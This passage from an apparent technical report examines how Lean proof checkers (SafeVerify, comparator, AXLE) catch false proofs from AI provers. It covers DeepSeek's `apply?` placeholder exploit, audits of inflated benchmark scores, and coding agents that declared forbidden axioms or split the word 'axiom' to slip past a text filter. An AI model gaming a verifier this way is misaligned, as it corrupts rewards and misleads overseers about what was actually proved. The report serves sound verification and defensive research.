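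GasStationManager had written SafeVerify before the DeepSeek case, to check code and proofs that people submit to websites. It combines comparison with replay and an axiom audit. According to its documentation, *SafeVerify*, it takes two compiled files, a reference file and a submission, and works as follows:

1. It replays the contents of both files through the kernel.
2. For each declaration in the reference file, it looks for one in the submission with the same name, kind and type.
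3. It requires definitions to have the same body as well, unless the version in the reference file depends on `sorry` and so leaves something to fill in.
4. It collects the axioms behind the submission's theorems and definitions and rejects any that are not among the three standard ones.

Zhu's objection does not hold because SafeVerify runs Lean's listing code only after the replay, on the resulting environment. A theorem that the kernel had not accepted would be absent from that environment, and SafeVerify would reject the submission at the second step. Zhu withdrew the objection after looking at how the tool works.

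Rute invited Carneiro to break SafeVerify. Carneiro thought it looked good but noticed that it replays only the submitted file, not its imports, so someone who controls an imported file can put an invalid declaration there without SafeVerify checking it. Lean can also run code from an imported file while the checker is still loading its environment. Neither problem affected GasStationManager's websites, which accept a single file and add it to a fixed installation of Lean. A training pipeline that works the same way also avoids both problems, but a system that writes whole projects is exposed to them.

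This limit became more important as AI systems began to produce longer proofs. After the AI system Gauss completed a large formalization of a strong form of the prime number theorem, Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, suggested running `lean4checker` on all the files and SafeVerify on the final statement. Carneiro explained that replaying each file separately is enough as long as every import is also checked, because each check shows that a file is correct if its imports are.

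### Comparator and the official advice

Henrik Böving was by then developing an official tool at the Lean FRO, the organisation that maintains Lean. It is called comparator, and he described its design in October 2025 in answer to questions from Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*. The user supplies a trusted "challenge" file with the theorem statement, an untrusted "solution" file, the names of the theorems to check, and a list of permitted axioms. *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, gives the steps:

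1. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox, which limits where the code in the file can write.
2. A separate program, also in a sandbox, exports the compiled declarations. Comparator reads only this export, so a damaged `.olean` file cannot attack it directly.
3. Comparator checks that every declaration used in the statement is the same in both files.
4. It checks the axioms behind each named theorem against the permitted list.
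5. It sends the solution through Lean's kernel. The user can have it also run nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

Comparator also replays the solution's imports, including those from Mathlib, which closes the gap Carneiro found in SafeVerify. Its results are still reliable only if the challenge file and its imports are trustworthy, the sandbox works, and nobody has already compiled the solution on the same machine, since the solution's code could have altered the challenge file during compilation.

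Comparator alone cannot check problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof. One example in the documentation is a challenge that asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The solver has to define a proposition, intended to be either `True` or `False`, and prove it equivalent to the hypothesis. But a solver can define the proposition as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. According to the documentation, such problems therefore require an additional reviewer, which could be a person. A training pipeline that relied only on comparator for these problems would reward a model for restating the question.

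The Lean Language Reference now presents these tools as a series of increasingly strict checks. The first two are the editor's check marks and `#print axioms`. The next is `lean4checker`, which the developers recommend running routinely on projects. They call comparator with an external kernel the gold standard and reserve it for high-risk cases such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large rewards, and unaligned AI. This advice covers most of what Rute requested in May 2025, including official support.

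### Comparator and the `apply?` bug

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* claims that comparator does not address the `apply?` bug behind DeepSeek's false proofs, but comparator's documentation contradicts this. According to the documentation, comparator guarantees that every theorem on the user's list proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only permitted axioms, and has passed the kernel. In Lean 4.12 and earlier, DeepSeek's theorems never entered the environment, so comparator would not find them in the solution. In later versions they enter the environment with `sorryAx`, which is not usually a permitted axiom. Comparator should therefore reject the proofs in either case.

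When Rute asked about this kind of exploit, Böving replied that comparator works only from the solution's compiled output.

The claim would be correct if it meant only that comparator does not fix the bug in Lean, since an editor running Lean 4.9 still shows no warning. Comparator is also harder to use on DeepSeek's original files because it needs an export program that matches the project's version of Lean, and the developers only started publishing matching versions of both programs with a test release of Lean 4.27 in January 2026. The documentation does not report a test on DeepSeek's proofs, so the evidence against the claim is the tool's design and its developer's account.

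### The cost of a strict check

Böving reported that comparator took 20 seconds on one processor core to check a recent solution to one of Paul Erdős's problems. He considered this acceptable for a final verdict but guessed that training would need a result within about a second. Jannis Limperg, who works on AXLE, explained that expensive graphics processors sit idle while a pipeline checks a batch of proofs. He asked for an option to skip replaying Mathlib. Böving declined because he wanted a pass from the official tool to mean only one thing.

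AXLE's `verify_proof` is designed for speed. It compares a submission with a reference statement, applies the usual whitelist, and rejects declarations marked `unsafe`, which can bypass the kernel. It does not replay anything, so it accepts the theorem `false` from the test suite of `lean4checker`. Xin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider such attacks rare among their users, and they advise adding a stricter tool when checking hostile code.

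They compared the three tools on 1,000 requests from AXLE's users, running four at a time on a machine with 16 virtual processors. The last column below applies their rates to the roughly 290,000 proofs in one pass of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's training:

| Tool | Median time per proof | Proofs per second | Time for 290,000 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_proof` | 0.97 s | 0.43 | 8 days |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 0.107 | 31 days |
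| comparator | 95.7 s | 0.026 | 129 days |

A laboratory would use many machines, and it could run comparator, the slower check, only on the submissions that `verify_proof` accepts, which were about 6 percent of this sample. If those took as long on average as the rest, the extra work would take about a week on the same machine instead of four months.

`verify_proof` and comparator agreed on all 938 requests for which comparator finished within ten minutes, rejecting 880 and accepting 58. This is limited evidence for `verify_proof`, the faster tool, because only the 58 accepted proofs can reveal false accepts. With no failures in 58 cases, the true rate of false accepts among accepted proofs could still be as high as 5 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The requests also came from ordinary users, whereas training rewards a model for finding whatever the check misses.

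SafeVerify rejected seven submissions that the other two tools accepted. All seven rejections were false alarms about private helper lemmas, whose internal names include the file name and so differ between the reference and the submission.

The table below shows how the checks handle the main ways to obtain a false accept. "Axiom audit" here means an audit that looks for the theorem by name and treats a missing theorem as a failure.

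| Route | Token scan | Sorry warning | `lean4checker` | Axiom audit | `verify_proof` | SafeVerify, comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorry` written in the proof | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Reject |
| `sorry` inserted by a tactic | Rejects only if the tactic is listed | Rejects, unless a bug hides the warning | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Reject |
| Theorem missing from the environment | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects, but Lean 4.19 could give an empty list | Rejects | Reject |
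| Axiom declared openly | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Reject |
| Axiom hidden by a macro | Rejects only if the word `axiom` appears | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Reject |
| Declaration added without the kernel's check | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Reject |
| Symbols in the statement redefined | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Reject |

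The table applies when the false step is in the submitted file. If the step is in an imported file, the sorry warning and the token scan miss it, `lean4checker` needs `--fresh` to check it, and SafeVerify does not replay it.

Developers of provers were slow to adopt the strictest tools. In late December 2025, Rute (2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, asked several of them whether they used comparator. Zhu replied that the team behind ByteDance's Seed-Prover had used neither comparator nor SafeVerify. The team required a proof to have no errors, no sorry warnings and only the three standard axioms, and for final submissions it also compared the statement with the original. The comparison had wrongly rejected a few proofs, for example when a standard line at the top of the file slightly changed the statement's stored term. If the team also compares statements during training, which Zhu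 did not say, these checks cover every row of the table except the one about unchecked declarations.

By 2026 comparator had at least one regular use. Lean's own leaderboard for AI formalization verifies all its solutions with it.

### Training against the checker

On 10 May 2025 GasStationManager wrote that AI developers needed a better proof checker, but should also accept that it will sometimes have bugs and design the training to cope with them. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and AlphaProof all learned directly from the checker's verdict. He expected that, with enough exploration, a model trained this way would find any flaw in the checker, and that each time developers fixed one, the next model would find another.

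Rute doubted that the bugs would continue. He thought DeepSeek had relied too much on the elaborator, a large and complicated program. A good checker would depend on a small amount of code that experts had inspected closely, and developers could also check proofs with independent kernels or by translating them into another proof assistant. Exploits would then be rare unless the kernel itself had a bug.

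Lean's kernel did have such bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it contained no `sorry`. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it exploited a fault in how the kernel handled certain nested types, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a short proof of `False`. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026), list this among several kernel fixes. Some of the bugs also affected comparator unless the user had enabled an external kernel such as nanoda.

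The episode partly supports both sides. GasStationManager was right that even the most carefully inspected part of Lean could fail, and checking proofs with a second kernel, as Rute suggested, would have protected users who did it. A second kernel would also make an exploit harder to learn, because an invalid proof would have to pass both kernels to earn a reward.

GasStationManager also worried that nobody would notice if a model broke the checker, because it would look like a model that had become better at proving theorems. He proposed adding "canaries", statements known to be false, to the training set, so that any accepted proof of one would reveal a fault. A developer could also include both a statement and its negation and see whether the checker ever accepts proofs of both.

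Even a few canaries could detect a fairly rare exploit. Suppose a model uses an exploit in 1 of every 1,000 attempts at theorems it cannot prove. With 100 false statements and 32 attempts at each, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96 percent. This assumes that the model treats canaries like any other hard theorem. Rute thought it might not try to prove an obviously false statement, so the canaries would have to be subtle. GasStationManager feared that if developers discarded every model they caught with canaries, they might end up with models that had evolved to avoid canaries. Nobody in the discussion had tested either possibility.

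His second proposal was to have a language model read each accepted proof without access to Lean and judge whether the argument was sound. He tried this on DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both noticed that the line with `apply?` did not prove its goal, but Zhu found that o3 also reported several errors that did not exist and that Opus 4 missed some that did. When GasStationManager gave the two models a valid proof from the same collection, whose long chains of tactics make it hard to follow, both declared it invalid.

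A reader this unreliable would make a poor reward because it would penalize correct proofs that are hard to read. It could still help choose which accepted proofs a person should look at, because it is unlikely to share a proof checker's bugs.

Chris Bailey, who took part in Rute's thread, considered a full replay unsuitable for a training loop. He also asked whether the exploit had made DeepSeek's model noticeably worse or had only inflated its reported results. GasStationManager answered that the model now sometimes produced false proofs where, with correct feedback, it could have learned to find real ones. Rute thought the damage was probably real but could have been much greater. He expected that if a model found the option that turns off Lean's kernel check, its training would collapse quickly, and the public would never hear of it because no company would release the result.

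Rute's compromise was to use a fast checker during training and occasionally run a stricter one on the proofs the fast checker had accepted. Any disagreement would point to a bug or an exploit. By then the model would already have earned rewards for the false proofs, so the developers would have to fix the fast checker and decide how much training to repeat.

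## Audits of accepted proofs and benchmarks in 2026

In August 2026, Vamshi and Yang reported tests of a new search method for theorem provers in which they ran `#print axioms` on every proof that their ordinary check had accepted. Rute had suggested a similar pairing of a fast check with a stricter one for training, but Vamshi and Yang applied it to finished models. For one of the three provers, between 31 and 44 percent of the Putnam problems it had apparently solved had proofs that depended on `sorryAx`.

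### The provers and the audit

The provers were DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (the smaller DeepSeek model from the 2025 case), a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover, and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B (another openly available prover). Vamshi and Yang compared two ways of using each model, without training any of them further.

In whole-proof sampling, the model writes a fixed number of complete proofs independently, and a problem counts as solved if the check accepts at least one. In tree search, the same model also proposes the steps of a plan in plain English and rates them. Each round picks a partial plan and extends it with four alternative next steps, and the model writes several complete proofs for each alternative. Four rounds make 32 attempts with two proofs per alternative, or 128 with eight.

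The four benchmarks were the test half of miniF2F, PutnamBench, and two collections of physics problems, LeanPhysBench and PhysLeandata. Every proof ran in Lean 4.15.0 through the Kimina Lean Server, and the ordinary check required it to compile and contain no `sorry`.

Vamshi and Yang added `#print axioms` and the theorem's name to each accepted proof and compiled it again. If the resulting list of axioms included `sorryAx`, they removed the proof from their counts. If such a proof also contained something known from the DeepSeek case, such as `apply?` or a lemma about cardinals, they deleted that part and confirmed that the rest no longer compiled. Because they audited every accepted proof, not just those with these signs, they could also have found placeholders that entered in some other way.

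The audit has two gaps. It checks the list for one name instead of comparing it with a whitelist, so a proof that depends on a declared axiom would still be counted. The prompt also lets the model begin its answer with the theorem declaration, and Vamshi and Yang do not describe any comparison with the original statement, so a proof of an altered statement could pass. The audited figures are best read as upper limits on the number of genuine solutions.

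### Results on PutnamBench

All the false accepts came from DeepSeek's model on PutnamBench, which has 659 problems in the version used here:

| Prover | Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted | Removed by audit | Remaining | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| DeepSeek | Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| DeepSeek | Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 | 41% |
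| DeepSeek | Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 | 43% |
| Goedel | Whole proofs | 32 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0% |
| Goedel | Whole proofs | 128 | 22 | 0 | 22 | 0% |
| Goedel | Tree search | 32 | 26 | 0 | 26 | 0% |
| Goedel | Tree search | 128 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0% |

These errors can change which prover looks better. With tree search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek's model appeared to solve eight more problems than Goedel-Prover, but after the audit it had solved eleven fewer.

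Extra attempts also helped DeepSeek's model less than they seemed to. In whole-proof sampling, going from 32 to 128 attempts increased the number of accepted problems by five before the audit, but by only one after it. A genuine proof needs an argument specific to the problem, while a placeholder can close a gap in almost any proof, so more attempts give the model more chances to get a placeholder accepted. The exact numbers are uncertain because each PutnamBench figure comes from a single run, whereas Vamshi and Yang averaged five runs on the other benchmarks.

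Goedel-Prover's lack of false accepts is unlikely to be luck. If 43 percent of its accepted solutions had been false, an audit of 36 solutions would almost certainly have found some. Kimina-Prover's lack of false accepts is weaker evidence. Vamshi and Yang say they audited all three provers on all four benchmarks, but they give PutnamBench scores only for Goedel-Prover and DeepSeek's model. On the other three benchmarks, DeepSeek's model had no false accepts either.

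They suggest that DeepSeek's model lacked the knowledge of formalized physics needed to write the surrounding proof that the exploit requires. That may explain the exploit attempts that failed to compile, but the model rarely tried the exploit. On PhysLeandata, it wrote `apply?` or another known sign of the exploit for only 1 of 200 problems, although it failed to solve nearly two thirds of them. It had only 16 attempts per problem, half the smaller PutnamBench budget, but this alone seems unlikely to explain so large a difference. The model appears to use `apply?` mainly on certain kinds of problem, not whenever it fails to find a proof.

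### Whether search exploits the check more

Tree search produced more false accepts than whole-proof sampling (11 versus 4 with 32 attempts, and 19 versus 8 with 128). Search may have made the model more likely to use placeholders, or it may have helped the model produce more accepted proofs of every kind.

The shares favour the second explanation. With 128 attempts, search multiplied the number of genuine solutions by 2.5 and the number of false ones by 2.4, so the share of false ones hardly changed. With 32 attempts the share rose from 31 to 41 percent, but the counts are small. If one more of the 13 accepted whole-proof solutions had been false, the 31 percent would have been 38. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.73 for the difference, so chance alone could easily produce it. The test is only a rough guide because both methods attempted the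 same problems.

The design of the search also limits how far it could amplify an exploit. Vamshi and Yang score each step of a plan by adding the model's own rating, between 0 and 1, to the fraction of the step's proofs that the check accepts. With two proofs per step, one false accept adds 0.5 to the score and makes the search more likely to continue from that step, but by then the problem already counts as solved. Unlike in training, the model's parameters do not change, and the next problem starts with a new search. The inflated score can therefore prevent a genuine proof only by drawing attempts away from a plan that would have led to one.

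The search prompt could still encourage placeholders, because it asks the model to write each step of the plan as a separate intermediate goal, and `apply?` can close one such goal while the rest of the proof compiles. Testing this would require counts of the attempts that used a placeholder under each method, but Vamshi and Yang report only the effect on solved problems.

In their abstract, they decline to attribute the counts to the search procedure. They later write that search could increase the number of such proofs from a model that already produces them, and both statements are consistent with the figures.

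### What the sorry scan read

Vamshi and Yang attribute the false accepts to the Lean 4.9.0 bug that hid the sorry warning from DeepSeek in 2025, and they report that the behaviour persists in Lean 4.15.0. This is hard to reconcile with Zhu and Morrison's finding that, under the 4.9.0 bug, the theorem never entered the environment, so `#print axioms` failed with an error. In the 2026 audit, the command listed `sorryAx`, so the theorems were in the environment.

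The one false proof that Vamshi and Yang print in full also differs from those of 2025. The problem, `putnam_1997_b5`, concerns towers of powers of 2, such as 2^(2^2), which has height 3. It asks for a proof that towers of height n and n − 1 leave the same remainder when divided by n. The model tries induction, but knowing the result for division by k gives little help with division by k + 1. The proof of this step ends, slightly shortened, as follows:

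```lean
simp_all [Nat.ModEq] <;>
(try omega) <;>
(try { simp_all [tetration, Nat.pow_succ, Nat.ModEq] <;> omega }) <;>
(try { apply? }) <;>
omega
```

`<;>` runs the next tactic on every goal that the previous one left open, `try` lets the proof continue if a tactic fails, and `omega` proves facts of linear arithmetic. `apply?` therefore runs only on goals that the earlier tactics failed to prove. It closes them with a placeholder, leaving no goals for the final `omega`. When Vamshi and Yang removed `apply?`, the proof failed to compile.

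The 4.9.0 bug involved an open universe level as well as `apply?`. The proof of `putnam_1997_b5` does not mention cardinals or appear to leave a universe level open. It uses `apply?` in the ordinary way, and even Lean 4.9.0 printed the sorry warning for such uses. Lean 4.15.0 prints the warning even for the short proof of `False` that triggered the bug, as Morrison's autograder test in Zhu's thread shows. A check that read Lean's messages should therefore have rejected the `putnam_1997_b5` proof.

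The check most likely searched the text of the proof for the word `sorry`. Vamshi and Yang call it a "source-level" scan and a "sorry-token scan", and note that the word does not appear in this proof. If so, the false accepts came from the known weakness of token scans and had little to do with the old bug. Reading the warnings would have caught the printed proof and probably the others.

This is uncertain because Vamshi and Yang also attribute the scan to the Kimina Lean Server, which Dos Santos and colleagues describe without mentioning a text search. The summary that Marco Dos Santos posted in May 2025 also marked one of DeepSeek's `apply?` proofs as unfinished, which a search for the word `sorry` could not have done. Either the server worked differently in version 2.0.0, which the 2026 study used, or Vamshi and Yang applied their own scan to its output.

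They may also have read a different part of the output. The Lean REPL, on which the server is built, returns a list called `sorries` along with the messages. In an example from LeanInteract's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the list gives the position of a `sorry` that the user had typed. The example does not show whether the list also includes placeholders that the user did not type. If it does not, a script that relied on it would miss `apply?`, just as a token scan does.

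Lean may also have printed no warning. According to Lean's *Utilities for creating and recognizing sorry*, it does not issue the sorry message for synthetic placeholders. `apply?` still inserted these in 4.15.0, and Zhu's `partial` example shows that Lean could still omit both messages. Morrison's test is evidence against this explanation, since the warning appeared there for the same kind of placeholder. Vamshi and Yang include the axiom list for `putnam_1997_b5` but not Lean's other messages, which would show whether it printed a warning.

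### Declared axioms in ProverBench

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, audits problem files rather than proofs. It covers 13 released versions of five benchmarks (miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench), with 10,318 entries in total. Many entries are copies or revisions of others.

The study used Lean programs that inspect each file after elaboration and report possible faults. They made 4,833 findings, mostly about arithmetic conventions such as division by zero. The paper counts 398 of the findings as proven faults. (Its text also gives the figure as 399, but the rows of the results table add up to 398.)

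Exactly half of those 398, 199 findings, came from the checker for "unsound axioms". All 199 were in ProverBench, which has 325 problems.

The paper gives two descriptions of this checker. In one, it flags both axiom declarations and `sorry` in proofs. In the other, it flags any axiom that the file itself declares and whose statement is a proposition. Only the second description fits the results, because unsolved problems in the other benchmarks routinely end in `sorry`. A checker that flagged `sorry` would have made thousands of findings there, and this one made none. The 199 findings are therefore almost certainly declared axioms.

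The checker does not test whether an axiom is false, as the true inequality `sol_prop` showed, so these "proven" faults establish only that a file declares an axiom. The checker could also miss an axiom that supplies an element of any type, such as the `undefined` that Graph2Tac found in the `haskell` package, because such an axiom's type is not itself a proposition.

The number of affected problems is unknown because one file can declare several axioms, so 199 findings in 325 problems do not mean that 61 percent of ProverBench is faulty. The study used language models to check many of the arithmetic warnings for false alarms, but it did not check the axioms this way.

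The study also did not measure how much the axioms raised any prover's score. It tested two provers on 20 faulty problems before and after correcting them, but the original versions were impossible to prove, so the results don't show the effect of an extra axiom, which makes a problem easier or leaves it unchanged. The effect also depends on the pipeline, because a prover can cite an axiom only if the pipeline compiles the proof together with the part of the problem file that declares the axiom.

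For reward signals, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends using a version of Lean in which the `apply?` bug is fixed, checking the output of `#print axioms`, and making verification as strict as possible. Vamshi and Yang's results show that a newer Lean is not enough. Their version already included the change that restored the missing warning, but their scan still accepted placeholders, which only the axiom list revealed.

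Another reason the paper gives for stating problems with `proof_wanted` is that it prevents the use of `native_decide`. This is true of the problem statement, for which Lean builds no proof, but a model submits its proof as a separate theorem, which can use any tactic the checker permits.

### What a finished model reveals about its training

An audit like Vamshi and Yang's measures how often a finished model produces false accepts under a particular prompt and check. It can also show that two models behave differently under the same conditions, as DeepSeek's and Goedel's did, but not that reinforcement learning caused the difference. The models also differ in their starting points and training data, and perhaps in how their developers checked proofs.

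The proof of `putnam_1997_b5` makes the cause harder to identify. A proof like it would have earned no reward during DeepSeek's training, because Lean 4.9.0 would have printed the sorry warning. The training may still have contributed, if rewards for proofs that combined `apply?` with cardinals made the model more likely to use `apply?` in general. But the model could also have learned the tactic from Lean files written by people. Vamshi and Yang do not report how many of the 19 proofs removed at the largest budget contain a cardinal lemma, which would help identify the cause.

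The measured shares also depend on the version of Lean. A newer Mathlib breaks some of an older model's genuine proofs, while `apply?` still closes goals. Vamshi and Yang cite a test in which a larger Goedel prover solved 86 PutnamBench problems with Lean 4.9's Mathlib but only 75 with Lean 4.19's. DeepSeek trained its model for 4.9.0, so testing it on 4.15.0 may have reduced its genuine solutions and made the false ones a larger share of the total.

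A clean audit also gives limited evidence about training. Goedel-Prover may have been trained with a strict checker, or with a weak one that it never learned to exploit. An audit of accepted proofs also leaves out attempts that the ordinary check rejected for containing `sorry`, and those attempts would show how often a model tries to submit unfinished work.

Comparable figures for other provers are scarce. According to Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, one version of SafeVerify is for checking the published solutions of ByteDance's Seed-Prover, including those for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the tool has been used on some submissions to PutnamBench's leaderboard. The index has no failure counts. Even complete results would cover only finished models. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a developer would have to run the same audit on the model just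 before and just after that stage.

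## Proof-writing agents and permitted placeholders, December 2025 to autumn 2026

The provers that Vamshi and Yang audited write one proof at a time, for a theorem someone else has stated. By late 2025, Lean users were also giving problems to general coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and read the results, and it continues until it reports that the task is finished or runs out of budget. In a Lean project, it can rearrange files, add definitions and lemmas, and rebuild many times. Most intermediate builds contain unfinished proofs, as a human author's would, so the pipeline has to allow placeholders during the work and reject them at the end.

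### Placeholders as a working method

An agent can start a proof with an outline like this:

```lean
theorem six_dvd (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have two : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := sorry
  have three : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := sorry
  omega
```

Each `have` states an intermediate fact. Given both facts, `omega` treats the product as a single unknown number and derives that 6 divides it. Lean reports no error, so the agent can go on to the two missing proofs. If the agent had planned to use divisibility by 2 and by 4, `omega` would have failed at once.

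AXLE, by Xin and colleagues, includes several tools for this way of working. `have2sorry` replaces intermediate steps with placeholders, which leaves an outline. `sorry2lemma` turns a placeholder into a separate lemma whose statement includes the variables and assumptions available at that point, and it can rewrite the original proof to cite the lemma. Agents can then work on the lemmas in parallel, and `merge` combines the pieces into one file, putting each lemma before the proofs that cite it and renaming lemmas whose names clash.

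These tools have to accept `sorry`, while AXLE's strict check, `verify_proof`, has to reject it. Xin and colleagues warn that in reinforcement learning a verifier that accepted `sorry` "would teach the policy to game the reward", but they do not report a training run in which this happened.

### Unfinished proofs in h1

Researchers at Meta and several universities built a system that keeps the two roles apart. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) describe a harness, a program that gives an existing language model its tools and decides when it should continue. It works in a loop:

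1. The model edits a working file. Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns the errors and the goals that remain open. The model can also search Mathlib and test fragments of a proof.
2. The model submits the file. If it reaches a limit on the number of turns first, the harness forces a submission.
3. SafeVerify compares the submission with the original statement and rejects placeholders and added axioms.
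4. After a rejection, a language model condenses the work so far into verified progress, lessons from failed attempts and useful lemma names. The model then continues from the same file.

Because of the turn limit, h1 can submit an unfinished file. SafeVerify rejects it like any other failed proof, but the model keeps the lemmas it has proved and continues. If the problem's budget runs out, the problem counts as unsolved, but the reported average still includes its cost.

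h1 has no training reward, since it does not change the model's parameters. In the training pipelines described earlier, an unfinished proof that the verifier catches earns 0, and the next attempt starts again from the statement. Within h1 a rejection costs only the computation already spent, so the model has no need to hide a gap in order to keep its progress.

One attempt went through 1,123 rounds of reflection, the most of any that SafeVerify eventually accepted, and each round followed a rejected submission. A validator in this position has to judge more than a thousand submissions in a row correctly on a single problem, while the model receives each rejection as feedback. If the model found a gap in SafeVerify, the problem would count as solved, but the model would be no more likely to use the gap on the next problem.

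On some benchmarks, h1 also accepts a checked proof that the statement is false. Moalla and colleagues found several faulty formal statements this way, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing hypothesis. Accepting disproofs also gives the model a legitimate way to finish when a statement is false. If only proofs of the statement counted, a submission could pass only by exploiting the checker.

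### Text filters and axiom audits around an agent

Another way to control an agent is to limit which part of the file it can write. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) use Lean to verify that systems such as robots and aircraft remain stable or safe. One model proposes a formula that would guarantee this, and the framework derives the inequalities the formula must satisfy. Automated solvers prove some of them, and a second agent tries to prove others in Lean. The framework supplies the definitions, hypotheses and theorem statement, so the agent may write only the body of each proof.

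LLM2Cert counts a proof only if it fits the fixed statement and passes an audit that rejects `sorry` and any non-standard axiom. In one example, a solver ran out of time on an inequality containing a cosine. The agent's first two proofs failed because of a missing lemma name and a mismatched argument, but it used Lean's messages to write a valid third. When the agent runs out of time, the unfinished proof earns no credit and the inequality stays unproved. The last attempt goes back as feedback to the first model, which can propose a different formula. LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 systems under this rule.

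*FATE* (2025), a series of algebra benchmarks, lets provers add their own definitions and lemmas and relies more on checking the source text. Its pipeline strips comments and rejects any file with keywords such as `axiom`, `opaque` or `unsafe`. It also standardizes the imports to Mathlib, which excludes axioms declared in other files, and requires the expected statements to appear in order. Lean then checks the proof for errors and `sorry`.

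Like other token scans, FATE's keyword scan would miss an axiom with a disguised keyword, and it rejects harmless `opaque` declarations. LLM2Cert's audit would find the disguised axiom.

### Agent solutions that failed SafeVerify

General coding agents often change the file around the theorem, which makes their solutions harder to judge. In November 2025 Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, asked other Lean users how to check a competition solution from Claude Code that had reordered the original file and added lemmas. They recommended SafeVerify and comparator. On 6 December Patel posted results for solutions that compiled without `sorry`:

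| Agent and model | Compiled without `sorry` | Passed SafeVerify | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 234 | 203 | 31 (13%) |
| Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex | 92 | 90 | 2 (2%) |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 39 | 6 (13%) |

Most of the 39 rejected solutions used `native_decide`, the tactic that runs compiled code. Patel had not previously heard of it and had not told the agents to avoid it. Some uses were trivial, such as calculating that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2. At the other extreme, an agent solved a Putnam problem about pairs of subsets of the numbers 1 to 10 by having the computer go through all of the roughly one million pairs. Patel considered this unfair because contestants cannot do it.

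A proof by `native_decide` is not a placeholder, and the statements in question are probably true. The proof whose error message Patel posted failed during SafeVerify's replay because the kernel could not find the compiled definition. This happened before SafeVerify compared the proof's axioms with the whitelist. The 13 percent for Opus 4.5 therefore mainly measures how often the model used a method that Patel had not ruled out.

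A breakdown by benchmark fits this explanation. On a sample of 300 problems, Opus 4.5 produced 139 solutions that compiled, and SafeVerify rejected 21 of them. Eleven of the rejected solutions were for miniF2F, perhaps because many of its school-level problems come down to a calculation.

The axioms are more serious. Patel reported that Sonnet 4.5, a general agent, occasionally declared one even though the instructions forbade it. SafeVerify rejected six of its solutions in all, so the table can contain at most six such cases. Patel tested finished commercial models, so the counts cannot show whether the cause was a reward for Lean proofs, some other part of training, or the difficulty of the task.

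Ignorance of the rules is a less likely explanation for the workarounds that Codex and OpenCode submitted to *FormalQualBench*. One submission wrote `axiom` in two halves and joined them, which an agent has no ordinary reason to do. This looks like an attempt to get past a text search, although the code alone is not enough to show what the agent was trying to do. The account is also second-hand, since it comes from Xin and colleagues, not Math Inc.

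In its instructions for the benchmark, Math Inc says that all proofs should be checked with comparator and `landrun`, a program that restricts what other programs can access. A successful build is therefore not enough for a solution to count.

### The placeholder count in the MIP* = RE project

Benchmark problems are usually short enough that a pipeline can check only the final file. A large project requires judging thousands of intermediate changes, and agents may build on an earlier mistake for weeks. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such project in detail.

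MIP* = RE is a theorem about interactive proofs in which a referee questions two provers that share quantum entanglement. It implies that the referee can verify any claim a computer could confirm given unlimited time. Part of the proof concerns a test of whether the provers' answers come from a single low-degree polynomial. Agents working under human supervision formalized that part in 63 days and wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean.

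The formalization began with a skeleton of definitions and theorem statements, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. A separate plan, called the blueprint, linked each claim in the published paper to its Lean version and recorded whether it was complete. Agents then replaced the placeholders with proofs one by one, and a task counted as finished when its theorem compiled.

This made the number of placeholders a poor measure of progress. On 29 April 2026, only the main theorem still contained an explicit `sorry`, but the blueprint listed 114 of its 283 target declarations as not fully formalized. Some proofs compiled because an agent had turned a missing step into a hypothesis. For example, the early version of the "self-improvement" theorem, which turns a measurement into a more accurate one, assumed, among other things, the properties it was supposed to prove.

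In May the supervisors had agents restore the statements from the paper. When this exposed a missing step, the agents put a `sorry` back and opened a task for it. The number of placeholders rose from one to a peak of ten, even though the project was closer to a real proof.

The last placeholder was filled on 23 May, after a condition missing from the published paper was added to the main theorem. The paper allowed a parameter k to be zero when the polynomials had degree zero, but in that case the claimed error bound is also zero and the theorem is false. No valid proof could have filled the placeholder without the extra condition, so an agent that removed the placeholder in some other way would have hidden a mistake in the paper.

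### Five checks on the agents' work

Lu and colleagues added checks as they discovered new ways for incomplete work to compile:

| Check | What it looks for | Date | If it finds something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom audit | `sorryAx` or non-standard axioms behind selected theorems | 15 April | The build fails |
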